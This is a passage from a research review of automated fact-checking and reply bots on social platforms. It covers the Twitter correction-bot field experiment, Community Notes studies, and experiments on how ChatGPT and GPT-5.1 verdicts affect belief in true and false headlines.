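# Automated fact-checking and reply bots on social platforms: what the research shows about their effect on misinformation

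## What these bots are and how their effects are measured

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether a claim is true and to report that judgement to people. On social platforms, the software includes reply bots, chatbots that users question about something they have read, and programs that draft the short notes some platforms display under misleading posts. A reply bot is an automated account that answers posts in public, either uninvited or because a user tagged it.

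Interest in these bots comes largely from a shortage of human fact-checkers. Professionals are generally accurate but struggle to keep up with the volume and speed of posts, according to *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026), a study of how people use the chatbot Grok on X (formerly Twitter). A chatbot can answer within seconds and in many languages. But its answer can be wrong, go unread or annoy the person it corrects, so researchers have to measure much more than accuracy.

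### Four forms of automated correction

Mosleh, Martel and colleagues (2021), in *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking*, studied uninvited replies on Twitter. Their bots passed for human users and replied to people who had posted false political articles. According to MIT News' *Does correcting online falsehoods make matters worse?*, each reply politely doubted the article and linked to a page on Snopes, a fact-checking website. Snopes had already debunked the articles, so the bots did not have to judge accuracy. The experiment therefore tested the delivery of a sound correction, not whether software can produce one.

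A summoned reply is a bot's answer to a user who tagged it, as in "@grok is this true?". The answer appears in the thread for anyone to read, and no person checks it first. xAI's Grok has worked this way on X since March 2025, and the AI search company Perplexity runs a similar account.

A private chatbot answer may come from the same kind of model as a public reply, but only the person who asked can read it. Examples include ChatGPT, Meta AI on Instagram, and the fact-checking bots in messaging apps. The user can dispute the answer and ask for more over several turns, which a single public reply seldom allows.

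An AI-drafted note is a short correction to a post that a program writes and volunteers rate. The platform displays it only if the ratings meet a set standard. X admitted the first AI note writer in September 2025, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by members of X's Community Notes team.

### How a language model checks a claim

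A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a large amount of text to respond to what a user writes. A typical system for checking posts works in three stages, which *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) describes as claim extraction, evidence retrieval and verdict. The model first breaks the post into verifiable statements, then searches for relevant sources, and finally writes a verdict, such as true, false, mixed or unsure, with its reasons. A model that skips the search relies only on its training data, which may predate the event in question.

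Errors can enter at each stage. If a post pairs a genuine photograph with a false caption, a model that extracts the wrong claim may confirm that the photograph is genuine without checking the caption. Retrieval can fail because the bot cannot reach a source. The researcher Renée DiResta, who built an AI note writer for the 2026 US midterm elections, reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) that state and local government sites frequently block automated visitors, so the bot often had to wait for a journalist to repeat what an election official had already published. Retrieval can also fail because a rumour is only an hour old and there may be no reliable source on it yet.

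Two benchmark studies give an idea of how much accuracy LLMs lose when they have to search for evidence. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), LLMs were 14 to 22 percentage points more accurate when researchers gave them the right evidence instead of search results. On one set of climate claims, verdicts were worse with search results than with no evidence. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues had a model check 293 claims against small collections of relevant passages, then made it search some twenty million Wikipedia passages or large archives of web pages. Its accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points.

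A fact-checking system can find the right evidence and still give the wrong verdict. One claim in the study by Pavlíček and colleagues was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country. The system found the sentence that refutes this, and the model's written reasoning reached the right conclusion, but the model then entered "supported" as its verdict. An automatic safeguard found no passage to back that verdict and changed it to "not enough information", which was also wrong. With the small collections, the system gave "not enough information" for 34 claims that had a definite answer, and for 33 of them the model had the complete evidence. The model was small, and the systems behind the big chatbots may well make such errors less often, but ten models from eight families made errors of the same general kind.

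### Community Notes

Community Notes began in January 2021 as a Twitter pilot called Birdwatch. Volunteers, called contributors, write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian et al., 2025) lists the entry conditions: at least six months of activity on X, a verified phone number and a clean record. New contributors can only rate notes at first. They earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match the notes' eventual status.

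During the pilot, X displayed the notes with the most helpful ratings, but contributors tended to favour notes from their own political side. X therefore adopted a bridging algorithm, which displays a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. If forty contributors with similar rating histories approve a note and nobody from the opposing camp does, the note stays hidden, while a note with far fewer approvals may appear if they come from both camps. A displayed note has the status "Currently Rated Helpful" and is visible to everyone beneath the post. Other notes have the status "Currently Rated Not Helpful" or "Needs More Ratings", and the general public does not see them there.

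The algorithm tests for agreement rather than truth. This gives displayed notes some credibility with people who distrust professional fact-checkers, but an accurate note on a bitterly partisan subject can fail the test, as DiResta observed with notes on election rumours.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and Threads, runs a similar system and has ended its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States. Its guide *Community Notes*, last updated in September 2026, lists the United States as the only full launch, with tests under way in sixteen Latin American countries. Meta says a note does not limit who can see a post or how widely people can share it. Any fall in the post's spread must therefore come from people's choices, such as a reader deciding not to repost it or the author deleting it. X likewise says it will not remove a post merely because it carries a note.

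An AI note writer is an automated account that may propose notes within this system, but people still rate them. Miller and colleagues report that X's own program drafted 52% of displayed notes in June 2026.

### What studies measure, and in whom

Studies of these bots report five outcomes, and a bot can do well on one and badly on another. The first is accuracy, which researchers usually measure by comparing the bot's verdicts with those of professional fact-checkers. They also have to decide how to count "unsure", because that answer is sensible when evidence is missing but not when it is plentiful. Accuracy figures soon become outdated because companies replace their models every few months.

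The second outcome is whether people believe a claim after seeing the correction. The third is the intention to share, which researchers measure by asking people whether they would pass the item on. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) asked separate groups about belief and sharing, because thinking about whether a headline is true can change what people say they would share. The fourth is the actual spread of the post, measured in reposts and views. The fifth is the later behaviour of the person corrected, such as the quality of the news they repost over the following day.

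A mistaken correction can make people doubt a true post. In *Social corrections act as a double-edged sword*, Stoeckel, Stöckli and colleagues (2024) showed social media posts to 6,621 people in the UK, Italy and Germany, some with comments that called the post false. The comments lowered belief in false posts, but also in true posts that they wrongly called false. Extra likes, extra comments or a link to a supporting website made no detectable difference, which suggests that readers did not closely examine the basis for a correction. The comments appeared under the names of ordinary users, but if people treat bots similarly, a bot's mistaken corrections would also lower belief in true posts.

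The audience matters as much as the outcome. A correction can reach the poster, who published the claim; the person who asked a bot about it; and bystanders, who come across the exchange. Uninvited replies are aimed at the poster, who often takes no notice: Martel, Mosleh and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting engagement with social fact-checks online*, cite an observational study in which Twitter users ignored 73% of corrections from other users. A summoned reply serves the asker first, and reaches bystanders only if they open the thread. With a private answer there are no bystanders at all. A displayed note sits under the post itself and so reaches whoever sees the post from then on, though most people who saw it earlier will miss the note. (Meta notifies some of those who had reposted or commented.)

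Results for one audience do not apply to another. A public correction might embarrass the poster into worse behaviour and still inform a hundred readers, but it would count as a failure in a study that follows only the poster.

### Discernment and backfire

To judge a correction, Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023) recommend in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work* showing people both true and false items and measuring discernment, the share of true items a person believes minus the share of false items they believe. They argue that measuring only belief in false claims can mislead badly, because a person may believe fewer falsehoods by believing less of everything. Discernment in sharing can be calculated the same way.

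If someone believes 60% of true items and 30% of false ones, their discernment is 30 points (60 − 30). If a bot then makes them more suspicious and lowers both figures by 10 points, their discernment is still 30 (50 − 20). Researchers who asked only about false items would report that belief in them fell by a third.

On a real feed this person may even be worse off, because true news is far more common than false news. Suppose the feed holds 90 true items and 10 false ones. Before the bot, the person wrongly rejects 36 true items and wrongly accepts 3 false ones, for a total of 39 mistakes. Afterwards, the person wrongly rejects 45 true items and wrongly accepts 2 false ones, for a total of 47. Discernment weights true and false items equally, however many of each there are. Guay and colleagues ask researchers who want a different weighting to say so before they run the study.

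A 10-point gain in discernment can come from two different effects. People may believe 10% more of the true items, or 10% fewer of the false ones. Believing fewer false claims also doesn't necessarily make people better at judging the next one. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that conversations with a chatbot lowered belief in misinformation but built no lasting skill in discernment.

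Corrections may backfire in two ways. In a belief backfire, the correction makes people believe the corrected claim more strongly. Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2021) note in *Backfire effects after correcting misinformation are strongly associated with reliability* that people often give this possibility as a reason not to correct misinformation. In a behavioural backfire, the corrected person shares worse material than before, whatever they now believe about the claim. Researchers almost never find belief backfires in survey experiments, but Mosleh and colleagues found a behavioural backfire in their Twitter experiment.

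### What each kind of study can show

In a survey experiment, researchers recruit people, show them posts or headlines, and randomly choose who also sees a correction. DeVerna and colleagues did this with 2,159 Americans and 40 political headlines, half of them false. Because the groups are random, a difference in belief between them is good evidence that the correction caused it. But the setting is artificial. The correction sits directly under the headline, false items are much more common than on a normal feed, and participants only say whether they would share something. Such an experiment can show how a correction affects people who read it, but not how many users would come across it.

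A field experiment also assigns corrections at random, but to people using a platform as they normally would, usually without knowing they are in a study. It measures real behaviour, including whether people ignore the bot, but seldom what they believe. Users and the platform can also disrupt it. Martel and colleagues planned to send 2,000 corrections on Twitter but sent only 1,586 before the company's security systems interfered. Some of their bots followed users and liked their tweets a day before correcting them. When such a bot also displayed the opposite party's colours, about 18% of its corrections were not delivered, compared with 4 to 6% in the other groups, probably because many users had blocked it. The users who remained in that group were presumably more tolerant, so a simple comparison with the other groups was no longer fair.

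Analyses of platform data examine what users and bots did without intervention by researchers. Bobek and colleagues collected 169,137 exchanges with Grok, enough to describe what people ask and how many people see the answers. These data do not measure belief, and they make it hard to establish cause and effect. Posts that receive a displayed note differ from those that do not, and all posts are reposted less as they age, so a drop in reposts after a note appears is by itself weak evidence that the note caused it. Researchers can compare posts with notes to similar posts without them. The platform can get stronger evidence by randomly choosing which users see a note, and Mohammadi and colleagues describe such a test from 2022.

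## A Twitter field experiment with uninvited corrections

In early 2020, Mosleh and colleagues used bots to reply with corrections to people who had shared false political news on Twitter, then recorded what those people shared next. Over the following day, the corrected users' retweets came from slightly less trustworthy news sources and had a stronger partisan slant and more toxic language. This behavioural backfire is troubling for anyone who wants to build a fact-checking bot, because the corrections were accurate and polite. Few other experiments have tested corrections on a live platform.

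### How the experiment worked

Mosleh and colleagues began with 11 political stories that Snopes had rated false. According to MIT News, these included claims that Ukraine had given more money to the Clinton Foundation than any other nation and that Donald Trump, as a landlord, had evicted a disabled veteran for owning a therapy dog. The researchers found 3,581 tweets that linked to the stories. They excluded users with very large followings and users whose politics could not be estimated from the accounts they followed, then chose 2,000 people, about three quarters of them conservative. A panel of 231 online workers read the tweets and judged that most of these people had shared the stories without criticism, so the bots were not mainly correcting jokes.

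The same four researchers later published a second paper, evidently on the same experiment, which describes the bots in more detail. Martel and colleagues created six Democratic and six Republican accounts with American men's names about three months before the first reply. They bought each account 1,000 followers and had it retweet politicians and news outlets from its own side. The bots used twelve wordings of the correction, all non-confrontational.

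In a stepped-wedge design, Mosleh and colleagues planned to correct every user and randomised only the day each user received the correction. The bots sent about 114 replies a day, within a single hour, from 30 January to 12 February 2020. The researchers compared what newly corrected users posted over the next 24 hours with what users still awaiting a correction posted in the same period. To keep the daily batches alike, they had first sorted users into blocks with similar politics, follower numbers and recent activity.

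Twitter suspended the bots before they could reply to 414 of the users, and Mosleh and colleagues kept those users in the comparison group. Another 132 users never received the reply a bot had sent them, for instance because their account was suspended or protected, but the researchers still counted them as corrected. This is a standard precaution against the bias that arises when some users block a bot. It makes the measured effect slightly smaller than the effect on the 1,454 people who did receive a reply (1,456 in the later paper).

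None of the users had agreed to take part, and the researchers did not tell them about the study afterwards. The bots could not send private messages to people who did not follow them, and Martel and colleagues thought a public notice would violate users' privacy by revealing that they had been in a study on false news.

### What changed over the next day

Mosleh and colleagues gave each news link a user shared the quality score of its site, so a true story from a fake news site counted as low quality. The scores came from fact-checkers, who had rated the trustworthiness of 60 sites: 20 mainstream, 20 hyperpartisan and 20 that publish fake news. The researchers measured partisan slant by how far the site was from the political centre. They scored the toxicity of all tweets, with or without links, from 0 to 1 using Google's Perspective tool.

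In the 24 hours after a correction, the quality of retweeted sources fell by 1 to 1.4%. Partisan slant rose by over 1% and toxicity by about 3%, according to MIT News. The tweets users wrote themselves did not change significantly on any of the three measures.

These effects are small. If a user's retweeted sources had averaged 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, a 1% fall would lower the average to 0.495, which nobody reading that user's feed would notice. The direction is more interesting than the size, since one might reasonably have expected a correction to make people more careful.

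### The attention account

The researchers had some reason to expect an improvement, because they and others had found in earlier experiments that a neutral reminder about accuracy improves the quality of the news people share. A correction also raises the subject of accuracy, but in public and about something the user has posted. David Rand, who co-wrote the study, suggested to MIT News that this shifts people's attention from accuracy to social matters such as embarrassment.

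The contrast between retweets and original tweets supports this explanation. People spend some time composing a tweet but can retweet in a second, so a distraction should harm retweets more. Mosleh and colleagues scored more links in original tweets (9,289) than in retweets (7,215), so a shortage of data on original tweets doesn't explain the contrast. But defensiveness could also explain why the quick decisions got worse. Someone annoyed by a correction might scroll through posts from their own side and retweet a few in irritation, without writing anything.

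The effects were slightly larger when the bot appeared to belong to the user's own party. If hostility towards the other party were the cause, the other party's bots should have had the larger effects, while embarrassment might well be worse in front of one's own party. Users seem to have noticed the bots' politics, because they were more likely to follow back a bot from their own party.

Failed deliveries weaken this evidence a little, though. Based on the failure rates that Martel and colleagues give for each group, about 5% of same-party corrections never arrived, compared with 11% of opposite-party corrections. The analysis still counts the intended recipients as corrected, so the opposite-party effect would look about 6% smaller than the same-party effect even if the two were identical among people who received a reply. Failed deliveries could therefore explain part of the difference,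 which is described only as slight.

A more serious gap is that every reply the bots sent was a correction. No group received a harmless reply from a similar stranger, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a correction from the effect of any unexpected public message. A group corrected in private would also have been a useful comparison, because private corrections should cause less embarrassment. The attention account is therefore plausible, but the experiment did not directly test it.

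### How far the result applies

The corrections came an average of about 81 days after the original tweet. By then many users must have half forgotten the post, and a stranger who dug it up may have seemed odd or even hostile. A bot that replies within minutes would reach people while they still care about the story. That could make them more receptive or more defensive, and the experiment provides no evidence either way.

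The main results also cover only one day. A 1% dip would hardly matter if it disappeared within days, but it might if it returned with each correction. The users also took the bots for people, and the embarrassment Rand describes depends on another person noticing the mistake. An openly labelled bot might therefore cause less embarrassment, or be easier to dismiss. Summoned replies differ again because someone in the thread has asked for them.

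It is also unclear how many users read the replies. *Differential impact from individual versus collective misinformation tagging* (2023), a study of Twitter users whose posts others had flagged as false, treats replies as hard to see in Twitter's interface. As a check, the study repeated its analysis using only people who had answered the correction and so must have read it. If many of the 1,454 users never looked at their reply, the effect on those who did was larger than 1%.

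The researchers did not ask whether anyone still believed the false story. A user might have accepted the correction and still retweeted worse material afterward. The researchers also did not follow the other people who saw the exchange.

### Belief backfire

The idea that corrections strengthen false beliefs owes much to Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler's *When Corrections Fail* (2010). They gave students mock news articles containing a misleading political claim, some with a correction. Conservatives who read the correction that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion became more likely to believe that it did. A correction about the effect of tax cuts on government revenue had a similar result. However, the weapons result did not recur among conservatives as a whole in the paper's second study.

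Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then looked for the effect on a much larger scale in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), testing corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people. They chose polarised subjects on which a backfire seemed most likely, but none of the corrections produced one. People of all political leanings generally moved towards the facts, although not always by the same amount.

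Swire-Thompson and colleagues offered a reason why some studies find that corrections backfire and others do not. They asked people to rate 21 false claims twice, and showed only some of them corrections in between. No claim backfired more among people who had seen a correction than among those who had not. The claims that seemed to backfire most were those that people rated inconsistently even without a correction. When ratings are inconsistent, some people's belief will rise by chance, and a researcher without a comparison group may attribute the rise to the correction.

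Reifler has since co-written *The Power of the Crowd* with Stöckel, Stöckli and others. The book concludes that corrections by ordinary social media users make misinformation seem less accurate. The Twitter result still stands because it concerned what people shared after they were corrected, but it is not evidence that corrections entrench false beliefs.

### How people answer a corrective reply

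Users' replies give some idea of how they took a correction. Martel and colleagues counted a user as engaging with the bot if they replied to it, liked or retweeted the correction, or deleted the false post. When the bot had not already followed the user, the bot's party made practically no difference to engagement (0.3 percentage points).

Users were 6.6 percentage points more likely to engage with a same-party bot if it had followed them and liked three of their tweets the day before. Most of the increase was resistance to the correction. Negative engagement rose by 5.2 points, while positive engagement rose by 1.4 points, which could easily be chance. The sample was too small to establish that the two increases differed. In a later survey, people felt more obliged to answer an account that had followed them, whether or not its message was a correction, so users may have replied to the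 bots simply because of the earlier friendly contact.

Human corrections get a similar reception. In *Corrective or Backfire*, He, Ma and colleagues (2024) collected about 255,000 replies that disputed false tweets about COVID-19 vaccines from December 2020 to July 2021. Only about one in seven received any answer. The researchers used GPT-4 to classify the 55,549 answers and found that 43% supported the false claim, 37% supported the correction and 20% did neither. The results are more favourable when counted by correction, since 13,482 corrections drew support and no opposition, while 11,893 drew opposition and no support.

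He and colleagues call that second group "backfire" replies, meaning that at least one person answered in support of the false claim and nobody answered against it. But that person may have believed the claim just as firmly before the correction, and may not be the one who posted it, because anyone could join in. The answers come only from people who chose to argue, so they leave out anyone who quietly changed their mind.

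The corrections that drew support were about 5% more polite than those that drew opposition, rejected the false claim less bluntly, and more often linked to a fact-check or another credible source. Polite replies with good links may work better, but the study cannot rule out that people write more politely to those who seem open to persuasion. The Twitter bots were polite and linked to Snopes every time, and the quality of users' retweets still fell.

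### Authors who receive a Community Note

*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, by Chuai, Renault and colleagues including Mosleh (2026), uses much larger and more recent data from X to examine what people posted after a note appeared under one of their posts. Unlike the 2020 replies, a note comes from the platform's own system and has been approved by raters who usually disagree, so the person corrected might find it harder to dismiss.

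The data cover 19,854 accounts and nearly 12 million original posts from October 2022 to June 2024. The researchers matched 29,049 posts that had a displayed note with 28,886 posts that had a proposed note that was never displayed. They gave each comparison post an imaginary correction time, at the same age as its matched post had been when its note appeared. For each group, they measured how posting changed from the four weeks before the real or imaginary correction to the four weeks after, then subtracted the comparison group's change from the corrected authors' change. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any trend the two groups share.

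A first correction changed the number of original posts by −0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) from −2.7% to +2.6%. Second and later corrections made no detectable difference either, even for users who had already received five or more, so the experiment found no sign that people learn from repeated corrections.

Chuai and colleagues used a GPT model to identify misleading posts that users wrote in the four days before and after the note. The number rose by 3.8%, with an interval from −0.7% to +8.4%. The interval includes zero, so the rise may be chance. But it excludes a fall of more than 0.7%, so any average improvement over those four days was probably tiny.

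The results were less encouraging than average for the quarter of accounts with the most misleading posts beforehand. Their original posts rose by 10.2% after a note (interval 3.6% to 17.2%). Their misleading posts rose by 8.3% over four weeks, but this increase was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for multiple comparisons. An 11.9% rise in misleading posts that were neither political nor highly toxic remained significant. The share of these accounts' posts that were misleading did not detectably change. The accounts seem to have posted more of the same, and perhaps to have moved towards subjects that attract fewer notes, but the data are not enough to confirm that they did so on purpose.

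X did not assign notes at random, so something else may have changed for the corrected authors at about the same time. The sample also leaves out accounts that were suspended, deleted or private by the time the researchers collected the data. And there is no way to tell whether an author noticed the note.

The most important difference from the 2020 experiment is that Chuai and colleagues counted only original posts. The bots' corrections in the 2020 experiment made users' retweets worse but did not affect their original tweets. The two studies therefore agree on original posts, and the newer one does not test the older one's main result. Notes can still be useful even if they don't improve the author's behavior, because they also reduce the spread of the posts they appear under.

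### Bystanders

People who see someone else being corrected have not published the claim themselves and have nothing to be embarrassed about, so one would expect them to be easier to persuade than the person being corrected. Leticia Bode and Emily Vraga have done much of the research on this question. In *See Something, Say Something* (2018), they showed people a simulated Facebook feed with a false story about the Zika virus. Corrective news stories lowered belief in the claim equally well whether they came from other users or an algorithm, including among people prone to conspiracy theories.

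Vithanage, Ransom and colleagues (2025) review this research in *Social Correction on Social Media* and write that comments from ordinary users can reduce false beliefs as much as corrections from a public health agency or the platform. This slightly overstates the evidence for user corrections. In an experiment by Vraga and Bode (2017), a single correction from another user did not reduce false beliefs about Zika, while one from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did. A bot that poses as an ordinary person may therefore be less credible to onlookers than an official source.

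*The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation* describes a larger and more varied experiment that also gave less reason for hope. Researchers showed short corrections to 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom. In Brazil and India, the corrections slightly reduced belief in false posts and willingness to share them, but often not by a statistically significant amount. In the United Kingdom, the effects were even smaller and not significant.

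Stoeckel and colleagues found that comments calling true posts false can also mislead bystanders. In their book, they suggest this happens because people seem to be swayed by whatever they have read most recently. Whether corrections help therefore depends heavily on how often the people making them are right. Vithanage and colleagues asked 150 Australian students to judge 20 posts and decide whether to comment. The students were less willing to dispute posts than to endorse them, but their disputes were more reliable than their endorsements. This may not hold outside the laboratory, because people with false beliefs about COVID-19 were more likely to dispute others' posts.

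The 2020 bots avoided this problem by relying on Snopes, so their replies might well have helped anyone who read them. But the bots replied to tweets that were nearly three months old, and by then most of the people who would ever see the false story had presumably seen it.

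## An experiment with ChatGPT verdicts beside news headlines

The Twitter bots took their verdicts from Snopes, but a chatbot that writes its own will sometimes be wrong or unsure, and readers may believe it anyway. DeVerna and colleagues tested this by showing Americans ChatGPT's assessments of political headlines. ChatGPT labelled 90% of the false headlines correctly, yet people who read its assessments became no better at telling true headlines from false ones. The final paper appeared in PNAS in December 2024, almost two years after the team collected ChatGPT's answers.

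### How the experiment worked

The researchers chose 40 real headlines about US politics from a pool of 317. Twenty came from false stories that Snopes had debunked, and twenty from true stories in outlets such as the New York Times and Fox News. Half of the headlines favoured Democrats and half favoured Republicans. Each looked like a Facebook post, with a picture and usually the story's opening sentence.

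On 25 January 2023, the researchers entered each headline once on the public ChatGPT website and asked whether the claim was likely to be true. This version of ChatGPT could not search the web. Three of the researchers then classed each answer as "true", "false" or "unsure".

The 2,159 participants roughly matched the US population in age, gender, race, education and party. The researchers asked 1,049 of them whether they believed each headline, and the other 1,110 whether they would share it on social media. In each group, some people saw only the headlines. Others saw ChatGPT's answer under every headline (the forced condition) or could click a button to reveal it (the optional condition). They knew the answer came from ChatGPT. The rest saw a short fact-check by a human.

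### ChatGPT's verdicts

ChatGPT labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines as false and the other two as unsure. It did much worse on the 20 true headlines, labeling three as true, four as false and 13 as unsure. If "unsure" counts as a wrong answer, ChatGPT was right about 21 of the 40, barely more than the 20 expected from random guessing between true and false.

DeVerna and colleagues suggest that the model's training data may have included more of the false stories, because they were older. But in a test they ran in 2024, they made GPT-3.5 answer only "true" or "false", and it called 31 of the 40 headlines false, including 13 of the true ones. This suggests another explanation, because a model that tends to answer "false" will catch most false headlines even if its training data didn't include those stories.

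In the earlier example of a feed with 90 true stories and 10 false ones, a bot with ChatGPT's error rates would label 9 of the false stories and 18 of the true ones false, so two thirds of its "false" verdicts would be wrong.

### Effects on belief and sharing

Without a fact-check, people were about 39 points more likely to believe a true headline than a false one. This gap, called discernment, was 4.5 points smaller with the forced ChatGPT answers (95% confidence interval for the change, −10.0 to +0.9). The drop may be due to chance, but the interval makes an improvement of more than about 1 point unlikely. With the optional answers, discernment was 0.3 points smaller. People who saw no fact-check were only about 8.5 points more willing to share true headlines than false ones, and neither ChatGPT condition changed that gap by more than 0.7 points.

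Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18.1 points for belief and 9.0 for sharing. Most of the gain for belief came from true headlines, which people believed 15.6 points more often. Belief in false headlines fell by about 2.4 points.

DeVerna and colleagues then compared the forced condition with the control group separately for each kind of verdict, an analysis they had not planned in advance. In the forced condition, belief was 12.75 points lower for true headlines that ChatGPT wrongly labeled "false", and 9.12 points higher for false headlines it labeled "unsure". Willingness to share was 11.1 points higher for true headlines correctly labeled "true", and 9.8 points higher for false headlines labeled "unsure".

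### Why catching 90% of falsehoods did not help

The overall result depends on how many headlines received each kind of verdict and how readers responded to it. The table uses estimates from the researchers' regression, which adjusts for age and education, so they differ slightly from the figures above. The last column multiplies each change in belief by the share of the 20 true or 20 false headlines it applies to. A rise in belief in false headlines counts against discernment.

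| Headlines | ChatGPT's verdict | Number | Change in belief (points) | Effect on discernment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 3 | +4.8 | +0.7 |
| True | Unsure | 13 | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| True | False | 4 | −12.0 | −2.4 |
| False | Unsure | 2 | +9.8 | −1.0 |
| False | False | 18 | +2.9 | −2.6 |
| All | | 40 | | −4.5 |

ChatGPT correctly labelled 18 false headlines as false, which gave it its 90% score, but these verdicts did not lower belief in the headlines. Belief appeared to rise by 2.9 points, but the rise is not statistically significant once the regression accounts for the same people and headlines appearing repeatedly in the data, so readers probably ignored the verdicts. For true headlines, the harm from four wrong verdicts outweighed the benefit from three correct ones.

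The human fact-checks did little to counter false headlines either. They helped because they confirmed all 20 true headlines, whereas ChatGPT confirmed three. Most of the possible benefit in this experiment lay in persuading people to believe true news, which was the task ChatGPT did worst.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets on how people use an AI's judgement, on subjects from skin cancer to news headlines. People changed their minds in only 34% of cases when the AI correctly contradicted them, and in about 20% when it wrongly contradicted them. People can therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they reject most of the good advice.

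Berger and colleagues had a person and the AI judge each case separately, then asked a second person to settle any disagreement. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 points. The method would suit an organisation that checks posts before labelling them, but hardly someone scrolling through a feed.

The way DeVerna and colleagues selected participants may also be flawed. To test attention, they told people in advance to answer "yes" to a made-up headline about the sky being yellow. In the conditions with a recorded failure rate, between 50% and 67% of people failed, and the researchers excluded them. Anyone who answered "yes" to everything would have passed, so the final sample may contain too many such people. That would make belief in false headlines look harder to reduce than it is.

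### The comparison with human fact-checks

The human fact-checks were better than ChatGPT's, and participants were not told that a human had written them, so the 18-point gain does not show that people trust human fact-checkers more than AI. Each human fact-check began by correctly stating whether the claim was true or false, then described the publisher as trustworthy or unreliable and gave a few supporting details. ChatGPT's answers were often long-winded and noncommittal.

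DeVerna and colleagues added the human fact-checks at the request of the paper's reviewers and collected those data from March to June 2024, a year after the rest. The human fact-check and control groups therefore took part at different times, and random assignment did not make them alike. The researchers adjusted for age and education, but the country's politics and people's familiarity with the stories may also have changed.

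A Penn State experiment suggests that people trust AI and human fact-checkers about equally overall. Researchers showed 291 Americans simulated posts with labels attributing the fact-check to either an AI system or human fact-checkers (reported in McVerry, 2026, *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons*). Participants thought AI was better at spotting suspicious language and humans were better at weighing evidence from several sources.

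### People who chose to see the verdict

In the optional condition, about half of the participants opened an average of 36.7 of ChatGPT's 40 answers, and the others opened an average of 7.5. People who opened an answer were 29 points more likely than those who didn't to believe a headline that ChatGPT had correctly called false. They were also 29 to 39 points more willing to share headlines of every kind.

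ChatGPT may not have caused these differences, because people chose which answers to open. Someone who already believed a headline may have wanted confirmation. People who are keen to share news may also be more curious about fact-checks. Participants with a positive attitude to AI were especially willing to share the headlines they had checked.

The randomised groups show roughly how much of the gap comes from such choices. People in the belief group opened about 54% of the answers. If opening an answer had raised belief in false headlines by 29 points, the optional group as a whole would have believed them about 16 points more often than the control group. The actual difference was about half a point. Most of the gap must therefore reflect who opened the answers and when, although the gap does show that many people read a correct verdict and still believed the headline.

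The same problem affects any study that compares people who summon a bot's reply with people who don't, because the two groups may already differ in what they believe and share.

### Which findings outlast GPT-3.5

The ChatGPT verdicts date from 2023 and are now of historical interest. In PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*, DeVerna called that version outdated and noted that participants saw only a single response. DeVerna has since benchmarked newer models, and a later survey experiment used verdicts from Grok and Perplexity. The average effect of −4.5 points is also tied to the older model, because it depends on how often the model was right, but how people respond to a wrong or uncertain verdict may change less.

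He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent*, studied this with a much better model. They had 705 Americans rate their trust in eight political headlines from 1 to 5, discuss each one with a chatbot that used GPT-5.1 and live web search, and rate it again. One version of the chatbot drew on left-leaning news outlets and took a left-leaning perspective, while the other used right-leaning outlets and took a right-leaning perspective. People used both versions in the first study and chose one in the second. Depending on the version and the study, the chatbots correctly labelled 80 to 91% of true headlines and 85 to 91% of false ones.

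Correct verdicts now raised trust in true headlines by 0.93 points in the first study and 1.09 in the second, and lowered trust in false headlines by 0.78 and 0.85. But when the chatbot called a true headline false, trust fell by 0.96 and 1.02 points, about as much as a correct verdict raised it. Calling a false headline true raised trust in it by 0.45 and 0.27 points.

How much a bot raises trust in true headlines depends heavily on its accuracy. If a bot called nine in ten true headlines true and the rest false, average trust in them would rise by about 0.7 points, based on the effects in the first study. If it got only six in ten right, the gain would be less than 0.2 points.

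The harm from wrong verdicts on true news therefore seems likely to persist. It appeared with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.1, and Stoeckel and colleagues found the same harm with comments from ordinary users. The chatbot's perceived politics had only a modest effect, and only for true headlines far from the participant's own views.

The finding about uncertainty is weaker. It rested on only two false headlines in the 2023 experiment, and He, Horne and Nevo found the opposite for false headlines. In their two studies, an "unverifiable" verdict lowered trust in false headlines by 0.49 and 0.66 points. For true headlines, the same verdict lowered trust by 0.63 points in one study and raised it by 0.19 in the other. The wording may explain some of the disagreement. In 2023, ChatGPT often began its uncertain answers by saying that the claim was possible, which a reader could take as mild support, whereas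 "unverifiable" sounds more like a warning.

People also don't seem to ignore correct "false" verdicts as a rule. In the 2026 experiment, GPT-5.1 began with a clear verdict and cited sources, and participants had to exchange at least one message with it. However, every participant saw a verdict between their two ratings, so some may have changed their answer because they thought the researchers expected it. The chatbots also had instructions to consult fact-checking sites such as Snopes, where the researchers had found the false headlines, whereas a bot checking a new rumour would have no existing fact-check to find.

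### Skill after the chatbot is gone

A chatbot that is usually right might still leave people less able to judge news without it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week test for this effect at the MIT Media Lab. The researchers recruited 105 people in the US and UK, of whom 28 dropped out and 10 failed attention checks, leaving 67.

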